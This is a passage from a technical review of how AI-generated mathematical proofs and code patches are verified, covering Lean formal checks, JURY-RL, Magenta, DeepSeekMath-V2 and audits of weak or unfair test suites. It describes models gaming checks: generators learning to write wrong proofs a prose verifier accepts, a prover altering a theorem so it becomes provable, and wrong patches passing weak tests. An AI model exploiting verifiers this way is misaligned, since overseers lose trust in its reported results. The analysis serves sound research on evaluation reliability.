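Of the accepted proofs with a formal verdict, 5 out of 275 (1.8%) are wrong. The correction applies this share to all 635 accepted proofs, which gives about 12 wrong ones. Of the rejected proofs with a formal verdict, 76% are wrong, which suggests about 277 wrong proofs among all 365 rejections. The corrected false acceptance rate is therefore 4.0%, even further from the true 23.75% than the original 5%. The corrected rate is too low because 90 of the 360 accepted proofs without a formal verdict (25%) are wrong.

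Estimating the error rate separately for each field may help. Suppose 200 of the 400 wrong proofs are in number theory, where the check settled 90 and the verifier accepted two of them. The other 200 are in combinatorics, where it settled ten and the verifier accepted three. The total is still 5 out of 100, but giving the fields equal weight produces an estimate of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{90} + \frac{3}{10}\right) \approx 16\%.$$

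This estimate is closer to the truth, though half of the calculation depends on ten proofs. The evaluator also needs to know roughly how many wrong proofs each field contains. The estimate will still be too low if the number theory proofs without a formal verdict are harder to judge than those with one.

An evaluator would do better to have experts grade a random sample of the unresolved proofs. If they graded 100 of the 600 in this example, they would find about 50 wrong ones, and the verifier would have accepted about 15 of those. That gives a false acceptance rate of 30% for the unresolved group, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. Combining this with the formal verdicts gives an overall rate of about 24%, with a range of roughly 15% to 35% if the number of wrong proofs is treated as known. The range is wide, but an evaluator who can get only 100 expert grades should probably use them all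 on unresolved proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promises more.

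About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formalization and 216 did not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results appeared without full verification. The two figures may count different things.

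OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to fixing an outdated citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them.

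Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this counts only those with a fatal error that someone had found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification.

The formalized results may also differ from the ones specialists most want checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae. One specialist's selection is too small to establish a pattern, but it suggests the overall 42% may not hold in every field.

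The formalized results alone would make a poor calibration set. A false theorem can't have a valid Lean proof, so the set would contain few false theorems and provide little information about false acceptances. Adding the withdrawn manuscripts would supply some wrong proofs, but only ones whose errors somebody had already noticed. An evaluator would also need experts to grade a random sample of the other manuscripts.

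Even a result with a Lean proof can have an unverified prose proof. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and the correctness of the proof in the paper is still unresolved.

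## Formal verdicts as rewards while generator and verifier learn together

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected all of their Lean labels before training began. But a verifier's error rates can change as the generator improves, so an alternative is to keep using Lean during training, in rounds like this:

1. The generator writes several proofs of each theorem.
2. The prose verifier scores them, and the scores serve as the generator's reward.
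3. A translator turns a subset of the proofs into Lean, which proves some claims, refutes others and leaves the rest unresolved.
4. The formal verdicts correct the verifier, either as new training examples or through a change in its threshold.
5. The next round starts with the updated generator and the corrected verifier.

Suppose the evaluator sends 200 randomly chosen accepted proofs to Lean each round, and Lean reaches a verdict on 80 of them. If Lean refutes 4 in the first round and 12 in the second, the verifier is probably accepting more wrong proofs in the second round. The verifier's own scores might show only that more proofs pass.

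Each system in this section runs only part of this loop. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on Lean's verdicts but has no prose verifier. *Magenta* uses Lean to revise solutions without training any model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues) trains a generator and a prose verifier together without Lean.

### What to do with proofs that get no verdict

How unresolved proofs are handled can change what the generator learns. Suppose the generator can prove a certain kind of theorem by algebra or by counting. Its algebraic proofs are right 60% of the time, and Lean can confirm 90% of the right ones. Its counting proofs are right 90% of the time, but Lean can confirm only 30% of the right ones. Lean never refutes a proof, and the prose verifier accepts 90% of right proofs and 40% of wrong ones. A proof that Lean confirms earns a reward of 1.

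| Treatment of unresolved proofs | Average reward, algebra | Average reward, counting |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reward | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Left out of training | 1 | 1 |
| Reward from the prose verifier | 0.75 | 0.88 |

If unresolved proofs get no reward, the generator learns to prefer algebra, although its algebraic proofs are wrong four times as often. Excluding unresolved proofs removes this bias but also the signal, because every remaining proof has the same reward. Scoring them with the prose verifier ranks the two methods correctly. But wrong algebraic proofs then contribute 0.16 of the 0.75, and the generator can increase its reward by writing wrong proofs that the verifier accepts more often. This fallback therefore brings back the risk of joint drift on the proofs that Lean can't check.

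### JURY-RL: a vote picks the answer and Lean decides the reward

Chen and colleagues trained models on 7,500 competition problems without using the answer key. Each model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A translator then writes up to eight Lean statements asserting that this answer is correct, a consistency checker selects one that matches the problem, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. The translator, checker, and prover stay fixed during training. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

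Lean checks only the answer here, so a solution that reaches it by bad reasoning earns the full reward.

If Lean doesn't accept a proof, JURY-RL uses a fallback called ResZero. Giving every solution zero would teach the model nothing, because its training method compares rewards within the group of eight. Rewarding the majority would reinforce an answer that may be wrong. ResZero instead gives the majority a small penalty and divides a reward among the other answers according to their popularity. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the eight solutions. For a minority solution $i$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority solutions that give the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these shares. The reward is

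$$r_i = \begin{cases} c\alpha^2 - c\alpha & \text{if solution } i \text{ gives the majority answer,} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The rewards always sum to zero. In the paper's example, four solutions reach one answer, three reach another, and one reaches a third. The table uses $c = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments. The last column divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, as the training method does.

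| Answer | Solutions | Reward for each | After scaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| Runner-up | 3 | 0.0858 | 0.84 |
| Lone answer | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

The majority answer loses almost nothing. Most of the penalty falls on the lone answer, and the runner-up gains, although Lean has checked neither. If instead seven solutions agree and one differs, the raw rewards are tiny, but scaling turns them into −0.38 for each of the seven and 2.65 for the other, even if the majority is right and the prover simply failed.

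When the majority answer was wrong, the runner-up was usually wrong too, because 78% to 85% of those groups contained no correct solution. ResZero probably helps by keeping the model's answers varied. The number of different answers per problem stayed high with JURY-RL, while voting alone soon reduced it to nearly one.

### Results against voting alone

Chen and colleagues tested three models on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The table gives the average scores.

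| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote, without Lean | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Lean, with majority vote as fallback | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Lean, with zero as fallback | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Lean, with ResZero (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beats voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points and roughly matches training on the answer key. When the fallback reward is zero, Lean's advantage over voting is smaller, and on Llama it disappears.

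Voting without Lean and Lean with voting as the fallback are the same reward, because both reward the majority answer whether or not Lean proves it. Yet their scores differ by up to 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to rewarding an unverified majority, which they say speeds up the model's collapse onto one answer, but plain voting also rewards an unverified majority. The gap must come from variation between training runs or from a difference that the paper doesn't describe. If runs vary this much, a lead of one to three points over voting is weak evidence for JURY-RL.

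Of the training-set answers the Lean pipeline accepted, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge. However, Lean accepted 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, while the judge added 80. Later in training, reusing stored verdicts for repeated answers reduced the time Lean added.

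Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's wrong acceptances mainly to translation errors. On two outside test sets, 18% to 20% of the translations that the consistency checker approved were unfaithful.

The two-answer test from Lin and colleagues could catch some of these errors during training. Their prover receives a reward of at least 1 for a proof that Lean accepts, and a bonus if the same proof works for several answers. In a loop like JURY-RL's, finding a second provable answer could cancel the reward.

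### Magenta: new mathematics or repaired code

A failed Lean proof should change the generator's behaviour only if the mathematics is wrong. In *Magenta*, a model makes this judgement while the system is still solving the problem. One model writes a solution, a second states the answer in Lean, and a third tries to prove the statement. Two judges, both run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, control what happens between these steps.

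The statement judge compares the Lean statement with the problem and the proposed answer. It is prompted not to solve the problem, and to approve a statement that faithfully expresses the proposed answer even if that answer is wrong. Without these instructions, it might reject wrong answers on its own judgment before Lean could test them.

When the proof fails, the error judge attributes the failure to either the code or the mathematics. Its prompt makes the code the default when the evidence is unclear. If the judge picks the code, the prover tries again with the same statement. If it picks the mathematics, the first model writes a new solution using the failed attempt and Lean's error message. If the attempts run out, *Magenta* returns the problem as uncertified.

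One AIME problem is to count the functions from a six-element set onto itself that return every element to its starting point after six applications. The model misread six as seven and answered 1. The statement judge approved a Lean statement with the correct exponent, 6, and the wrong answer, 1. The prover's printed attempt then changed the exponent to 7, which makes the theorem true. *Magenta* compares the final theorem with the approved statement, so it would reject this proof even if every line were valid. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the next solution gave the right answer, 396.

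The team removed the statement judge in a test on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, so the system accepted the first statement that compiled.

| | With statement judge | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems with an accepted Lean proof | 19 | 11 |
| Proofs with the right answer | 19 | 6 |
| Proofs with a wrong answer | 0 | 5 |

Removing the judge also reduced the number of proofs, probably because the system could get stuck on an unfaithful statement that had no proof. Of the five wrong certificates, three proved a goal that was weakened or had the answer built in, one left out an essential part of the problem, and one mistranslated the geometry.

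Finding no false certificates among 19 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 15%, by the formula in the previous section. The test also counts a certificate as false only if the final answer is wrong, so a certificate that proves only a trivial statement like $16 = 16$ could pass.

The team tested the error judge only as part of the whole correction process, which they replaced with independent attempts at a proof. This also removed Lean's error messages and the chance to revise a wrong answer. Without correction, the system solved 29 of the 30 AIME problems and one of the six 2026 IMO problems, while the full system solved all of them. Correction clearly helped on the IMO, but the gain could have come from the error messages alone.

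An analysis of 14 failures that the error judge had blamed on mathematics gives some idea of the judge's reliability. Four came from misreading the problem, four from unsupported steps, three from calculation errors and one from an invalid construction. In the other two, repeated attempts to repair the Lean code had failed, which doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong. In a training loop, such cases would penalize the generator for the prover's failures.

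### DeepSeekMath-V2: two models and no formal check

Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to write a criticism of each proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ is the expert's.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if its criticism describes an error that isn't there. The team therefore had experts grade the criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade penalizes invented errors. The average grade for criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier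 assigned those grades, so part of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier grades highly, even if they are no more accurate.

The generator writes a proof and then scores its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the grade for its self-criticism. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting that the proof fails and nothing for calling it perfect.

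The incentive reverses when the verifier misses an error. Suppose a proof has a gap but the verifier gives it 1. A generator that also scores itself 1 can earn the full reward, while one that reports the gap and scores itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88. The generator then learns to overlook the same errors as the verifier.

As the generator improved, the team used its proofs as new training data for the verifier. In the last two rounds, when models supplied all the labels, the verifier criticized each proof several times and the meta-verifier checked each reported error. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or 1 if no criticism was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

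Repeated criticism works well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each criticism has an independent 10% chance of finding a gap, all 32 criticisms in a set will miss it only about 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a gap that the verifier never detects.

Expert grading provides some outside evidence. Experts judged that the system fully solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO and 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its proofs for those problems had also passed all 64 of its own checks, so the verifier had not drifted far on those proofs. But these were the highest-scoring proofs from a long search, and the paper doesn't report the verifier's error rate after each training round.

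Later systems have adopted similar loops. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses DeepSeekMath-V2's method when solving problems. It writes 128 proofs, checks each 64 times and refines the best for up to eight rounds, stopping early if the average score reaches 0.99999. Aletheia, a 2026 research system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, uses separate agents for writing, checking and revising, all built on Google's Gemini Deep Think.

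*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also shows how far a model's grades can differ from people's. Another DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on an advanced olympiad benchmark and gave them an average of 73.8, 11.9 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7, 4.2 points below it. Using the first score in a training loop would have overstated progress.

### The evidence on joint drift

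Researchers could test whether formal verdicts prevent joint drift by training two copies of the same generator-verifier pair, one with Lean's corrections and one without. After each round, experts would grade a random sample of proofs from both copies, including those that Lean couldn't settle, to measure each verifier's false acceptance rate. None of the studies discussed here runs this experiment or tracks a prose verifier's errors against formal verdicts from round to round.

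The closest evidence comes from JURY-RL, where the Lean pipeline stayed fixed while the model trained. As they trained the 7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues recorded how often the majority answer was right and how often the pipeline accepted it. They report that about 85% of the accepted answers were right throughout training. The last two rows of the table use the more exact figure of 84.5% from the training set.

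| | Start | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority answer right | 50.9% | 67.9% |
| Majority answer accepted | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| Accepted but wrong (estimate) | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| False acceptance rate (estimate) | 17% | 34% |

So the pipeline's false acceptance rate seems to have doubled, even though the share of its acceptances that were right stayed constant. There were fewer wrong answers, but about a third of them now passed. The estimates are rough, because the 84.5% is a separate measurement. Some of the "wrong" answers may also be right but written in a form that didn't match the answer key.

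The model may have been learning wrong answers that the pipeline rewarded. Or it may have stopped making the errors the pipeline could catch, leaving mostly errors on badly translated problems. Training a second copy of the model on the answer key and running its answers through the same pipeline would help distinguish these explanations. If the second copy's false acceptance rate also doubled, the pipeline's rewards would not be the cause.

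These figures give no sign that the model came to favour answers that are easy to formalize. The share of answers the pipeline accepted rose by 17.7 percentage points and the share that were correct rose by 17.0, so greater accuracy explains nearly all of the increase in acceptance. But this is a weak test, because each problem has only one correct answer, so the model can't choose another that is easier to formalize. A generator of prose proofs can choose between algebra and counting, as in the earlier example. Researchers could test for this preference by giving the generator theorems with two known proofs and recording how often it uses each as training proceeds.

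## How weak and wrong tests distort the reference for code

Executed tests avoid two of the problems with Lean. Nobody has to translate a program before running it, and nearly every program gets a verdict. But an incorrect program can pass and a correct one can fail, as this short Python function shows.

```python
# Task: return the largest number in a list.
# Raise a ValueError if the list is empty.
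def largest(xs):
    if not xs:
        raise ValueError("no numbers given")
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

assert largest([3, 1, 2]) == 3
assert largest([7]) == 7
```

Both tests pass, but the function returns 0 for `[-5, -2]`, because neither number is greater than the starting value. The suite has too few tests to catch the bug, so it falsely accepts the function. Changing `best = 0` to `best = xs[0]` fixes it. Now suppose the suite also contains this test.

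```python
try:
    largest([])
except ValueError as error:
    assert str(error) == "list is empty"
```

The corrected function fails because its message is "no numbers given". The task required a `ValueError` but didn't specify the wording, so this is a false rejection. The full three-test suite rejects the correct function but would accept the buggy one if its message happened to match. A verifier that judged both versions correctly would then score zero out of two against these tests.

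### The same mistake on every run

Repeating a check helps with random mistakes but not with consistent ones, as with the repeated criticisms in DeepSeekMath-V2. A test suite accepts the same wrong programs on every run, so rerunning it will not catch them.

Random and repeated errors also affect training differently. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which randomly flipping up to 15% of the rewards, with new flips each time, did little harm. But a weak test suite rewards the same wrong program every time the model writes it. If a prose verifier were trained on the suite's labels, explanations of that program would also be repeatedly marked correct, and the verifier could learn the mistake as a rule.

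### Wrong programs that pass

Estimates of how often tests accept wrong programs vary widely. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, and submitted them to the practice site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

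*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) estimates a false acceptance rate of only 1.85%. The models it evaluates repair programs with inserted bugs, and it keeps a bug only if the tests fail on it. The tests can therefore detect at least the bugs that the models have to fix, which isn't guaranteed when models write programs from scratch.

A larger audit covers SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks drawn from real software projects on GitHub. Each task contains an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code before the fix. A coding agent reads the issue and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which succeeds if it passes hidden tests. In collections like this, the only check on the tests is usually that the original developers' fix passes them and the unfixed code fails them.

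Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review patches that had passed their tests. They counted a patch as a false acceptance only if both models called it incorrect and a counterexample confirmed that it broke something that used to work. Each counterexample was a script that gave the same output on the unfixed code and the developers' fix but a different output on the patch. One patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, passed every test but ignored an option called `into`.

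By this standard, 484 of 1,854 distinct passing patches (26.1%) were wrong, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one that was wrong. A perfect verifier would reject these wrong patches, but because the tests count them as correct, it would appear to reject about a quarter of the correct patches.

The true share could be higher, because the counterexamples can't detect a patch that only partly fixes the reported bug, and the models didn't agree that another 37.3% of the patches were correct. But the counterexamples may also rule out some acceptable patches. Two team members judged 15 of the patches classified as wrong without seeing the verdicts. One considered only 10 of them incorrect, and the other only 12.

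### What larger suites can catch

The 2023 project EvalPlus enlarged the test suites of existing benchmarks. Ma and colleagues report that it used 80 times as many tests and lowered pass rates by 15%.

Adding still more tests eventually stops helping, because tests overlap. Suppose each test has a probability $p$ of catching a wrong program. If the tests were independent, $n$ of them would catch it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With an average correlation $\rho$ between tests, Ma and colleagues replace $n$ with a smaller effective number, which gives an approximate upper bound on the detection rate:

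$$1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 59% for 50 tests and 62% for 100, and it never exceeds 65%. Fifty independent tests would catch more than 99%. So a few tests of neglected cases, such as a list of negative numbers, can help more than hundreds of similar ones.

Ma and colleagues also had a model study people's correct solutions and failed submissions, then write tests. These tests caught 90.62% of wrong submissions but caught every known wrong submission for only 32.58% of the problems. The second figure matters more to an evaluator who needs a reliable label on each problem.

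In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into new tests. To avoid false rejections, they kept a test only if it accepted the developers' fix and every passing patch they hadn't counted as wrong. The remaining 493 tests covered 143 tasks and rejected 264 of the 484 wrong patches. In a sample of patches from later training runs, the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong ones, mainly because about half of the wrong patches were for tasks without new tests.

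On one task, five of the seven passing patches were wrong, and each yielded a new test. The team discarded four of these tests because they also rejected patches on which the two models disagreed. The remaining test caught one of the five wrong patches, so this caution left the other four undetected.

### Correct programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 GitHub tasks that people screened for unfair tests. OpenAI later examined 138 of them that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 16% of the whole set. The rate for the other 362 is probably lower, since OpenAI picked the tasks where unfair tests were most likely.

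SWE-bench Pro adds written requirements to each issue to prevent the problem. But in a second audit, which Zhang and colleagues cite, OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken.

Zhang and colleagues checked SWE-Gym's tests for false rejections one assertion at a time. When either of two models flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on the disputed point, then ran the tests. The team concluded that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct patches. In about half of these tasks, the test required behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. In others, it required an exact string, an unspecified interface or an arbitrary design choice.

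The agents ran the tests, but a model still decided whether each alternative patch reflected a reasonable reading of the issue. Two team members separately reviewed 45 of the disputed assertions. For 33 of them, both concluded that neither the issue nor the existing code settled what the assertion required.

Repairing the tasks gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a patch. One issue, much like the example with `largest`, reported a missing error but didn't give the message that the test required. The study's 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at this task, but succeeded in seven of eight after the team added the message to the issue. Across 154 repaired tasks, the number of successful attempts out of eight rose by an average of 2.1, while the average didn't change on 92 unaltered tasks that the team measured again. Some of the added requirements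 also revealed where the fix belonged, which could account for part of the improvement.

A task with an unfair test can still give many correct labels, so the 55% isn't the share of rejections that are wrong. To estimate that share more closely, the team removed the disputed assertions where it could and reran failed patches from two training runs. About 20% of the failed patches on the affected tasks then passed. More would probably have passed if the team could have removed every disputed assertion, but passing the remaining tests doesn't prove a patch is correct.

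Unfair tests were more common on tasks the model never solved (74%) than on those it sometimes solved (20%). An evaluator should therefore be careful about treating failures on hard tasks as examples of wrong work. Dropping every unsolved task would remove many false rejections, but it would also remove the hard tasks with fair tests and keep the unfair tests on tasks the model sometimes solves.

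### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the task, averaged over three training runs. The original and audited sets had similar difficulty.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
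| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with new tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave better results than training on the original ones, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. The runs' results overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't help on average, probably because they had little influence on training. As in JURY-RL, the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail.

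Unfair tests influence training only on tasks the model sometimes solves. One issue asked for a warning about an outdated way of calling a function, and a hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only that test. The reward trained the model to match the developers' wording, which it may have remembered from the real project.

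Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. But wrong patches can also pass the benchmarks' own tests, so these scores can't show whether the model now writes fewer of them.

### Filtering by a model judge

When a model writes the tests, both kinds of error are likely. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming exercises for which another model had written the problems, solutions and tests. For some versions of the training data, they kept only solutions that passed all the tests. For others, GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the solution it considered correct, without running any code.

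Data selected by the judges worked better for training than data filtered with a minimal test suite, and about as well as data filtered with tests written to cover edge cases. The judges' selections and those of the edge-case tests overlapped by only about a third.

Experts reviewed the minimal test suites for 300 solutions and considered only 21% of the suites correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Some of those solutions may still be wrong, since the junior experts' tests could also miss errors.

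Requiring a solution to pass more of these tests doesn't necessarily improve the training data. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the trained model's average score by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it, as the stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. Each added test can also reject a correct solution if the test is faulty.

This experiment doesn't show that the judges were more accurate than the tests, because a filter can produce useful training data by keeping varied and difficult problems even if it lets in more errors. When Gureja and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems, training on those that mostly passed the tests gave a score 3 points higher than training on those that mostly failed, so even poor tests carried some information about correctness. The next section covers a separate test, which compares a judge's verdicts on individual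 patches with execution.

### One model, two suites

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) measures how weak tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and analyses before collecting the data. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In one version, a program earned a reward by passing MBPP's own tests, about three per problem. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from EvalPlus instead, about 105 per problem. The versions were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps.

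Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and counted those that passed the ordinary tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted well on which problems the ordinary tests would later reward doubtful programs (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 problems this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

The overall share was about 15% of rewarded programs. The paper also gives 8.82%, which is probably a share of all programs.

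A program that fails the extra tests may still be correct. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such programs from the ordinary runs and confirmed real errors in 1,342 (47.57%). The others included correct code rejected by a faulty extra test, programs that failed on inputs the problem didn't allow, and programs that ran out of time. The estimated share with real errors started at 68.84% and fell as the review identified more of these cases. The hardened suite therefore caught some wrong programs that the original tests had accepted, but it also rejected some correct ones.

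The ordinary tests made training look more successful than it was, giving a reward 8.37 percentage points higher than the extra tests did. On 292 held-out problems, all scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the hardened suite were only 0.20 points better than those trained on the ordinary tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The upper end of that interval is well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect small.

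Part of the explanation may be that correct programs and wrong programs that pass the tests earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong ones when both appear in a group of eight attempts. However, in about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Those groups could have taught the model to make more of these errors, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed roughly constant during training. Untrained models already produced most of the common wrong outputs.

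Two other small models gave broadly similar results during training. Neither showed growth in these errors in longer runs of 800 steps, though the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in one of them.

These results cover only small models and short exercises. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which deliberately planted, systematic false acceptances stalled training or made it collapse. Weak tests can therefore do serious harm, even if the ones here didn't.

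Tests that do little harm in training can still be a bad reference for a verifier. Nearly half of the rewarded programs on the flagged problems failed the extra tests, so passing the original tests on those problems is a poor label for calibration. Sampling 16 programs per problem is an easy way to find such problems before using the labels. Repairs could start with the test suites for the 18 of 250 problems that accounted for about half of the doubtful rewards.

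### Tests that share the code's false premise

A bigger suite may not help if the test writer shares the programmer's false belief. Suppose the description of `largest` wrongly says that the list contains only positive numbers. The programmer could then start from 0, and the test writer would have no reason to try `[-5, -2]`. As the earlier arithmetic showed, shared errors like this can make a verifier look better than it is.

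*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a sentence with a false premise to the descriptions of programming problems and leaving the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and tests written under the same description selected one. The hidden tests then showed whether the selected program was correct and whether any of the 64 were. The table gives percentages of problems before and after adding the false premise.

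| Model and benchmark | A correct program among the 64 | Selected program correct | Correct program missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MBPP | 83.6 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 64.7 | 11.0 → 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MBPP | 78.7 → 78.7 | 74.7 → 68.7 | 4.0 → 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 90.5 → 84.0 | 85.8 → 72.0 | 4.7 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval+ | 95.3 → 86.7 | 86.7 → 73.3 | 8.7 → 13.3 |

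On MBPP, a correct program was available about as often as before, but the tests selected it less often. This could have happened simply because the 64 programs now included more wrong ones. To check, He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false premise only from the test writer's instructions. The tests then missed fewer correct programs with all three models.

The false premise also made the tests less likely to contain an input that violated it and so could expose the error. The share of tests with such an input fell by 9.6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12.9 for the 14-billion one and 18.9 for the 32-billion one. A true but irrelevant sentence had little effect. The drop may have been greater for the larger models because they followed their instructions more closely.

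Writing more tests or more programs helped little as long as program selection still relied on a test writer misled by a false premise. Evidence that didn't depend on that premise, such as a separate check of how well each program handled unusual inputs, helped more. He et al. report that this approach gained 5.40 percentage points.

He and colleagues call a program wrong if it relies on a false premise in the task description, because they know the original task. One could object that such a program has done what the description asked. In practice, people may have only the flawed description, and they would have to recognise the false premise before they could remove it.

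An evaluator who uses tests as a reference for explanations of code is in a better position, because the task usually exists separately from the explanation. The test writer should see the task but not the explanation. If the explanation of `largest` includes the false claim that lists never contain negative numbers, a test writer who has read it may leave out the one input that would reveal the error.

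## Judging explanations of code against execution

Running a program tests the program but not the explanation that comes with it. Here is a repaired Python function with the two tests in its suite.

```python
# Task: return the first item that equals an earlier one, or None.
def first_repeat(xs):
    if not xs:                    # added by the patch
        return None
    for i in range(len(xs)):
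        for j in range(i):        # was: range(i + 1)
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return xs[i]
    return None

assert first_repeat([1, 2, 2]) == 2   # failed before the patch
assert first_repeat([]) is None
```

Suppose the patch comes with this explanation: "The function compares each item with the ones before it, handles the empty list and runs in quadratic time. The old version failed because it didn't check for an empty list."

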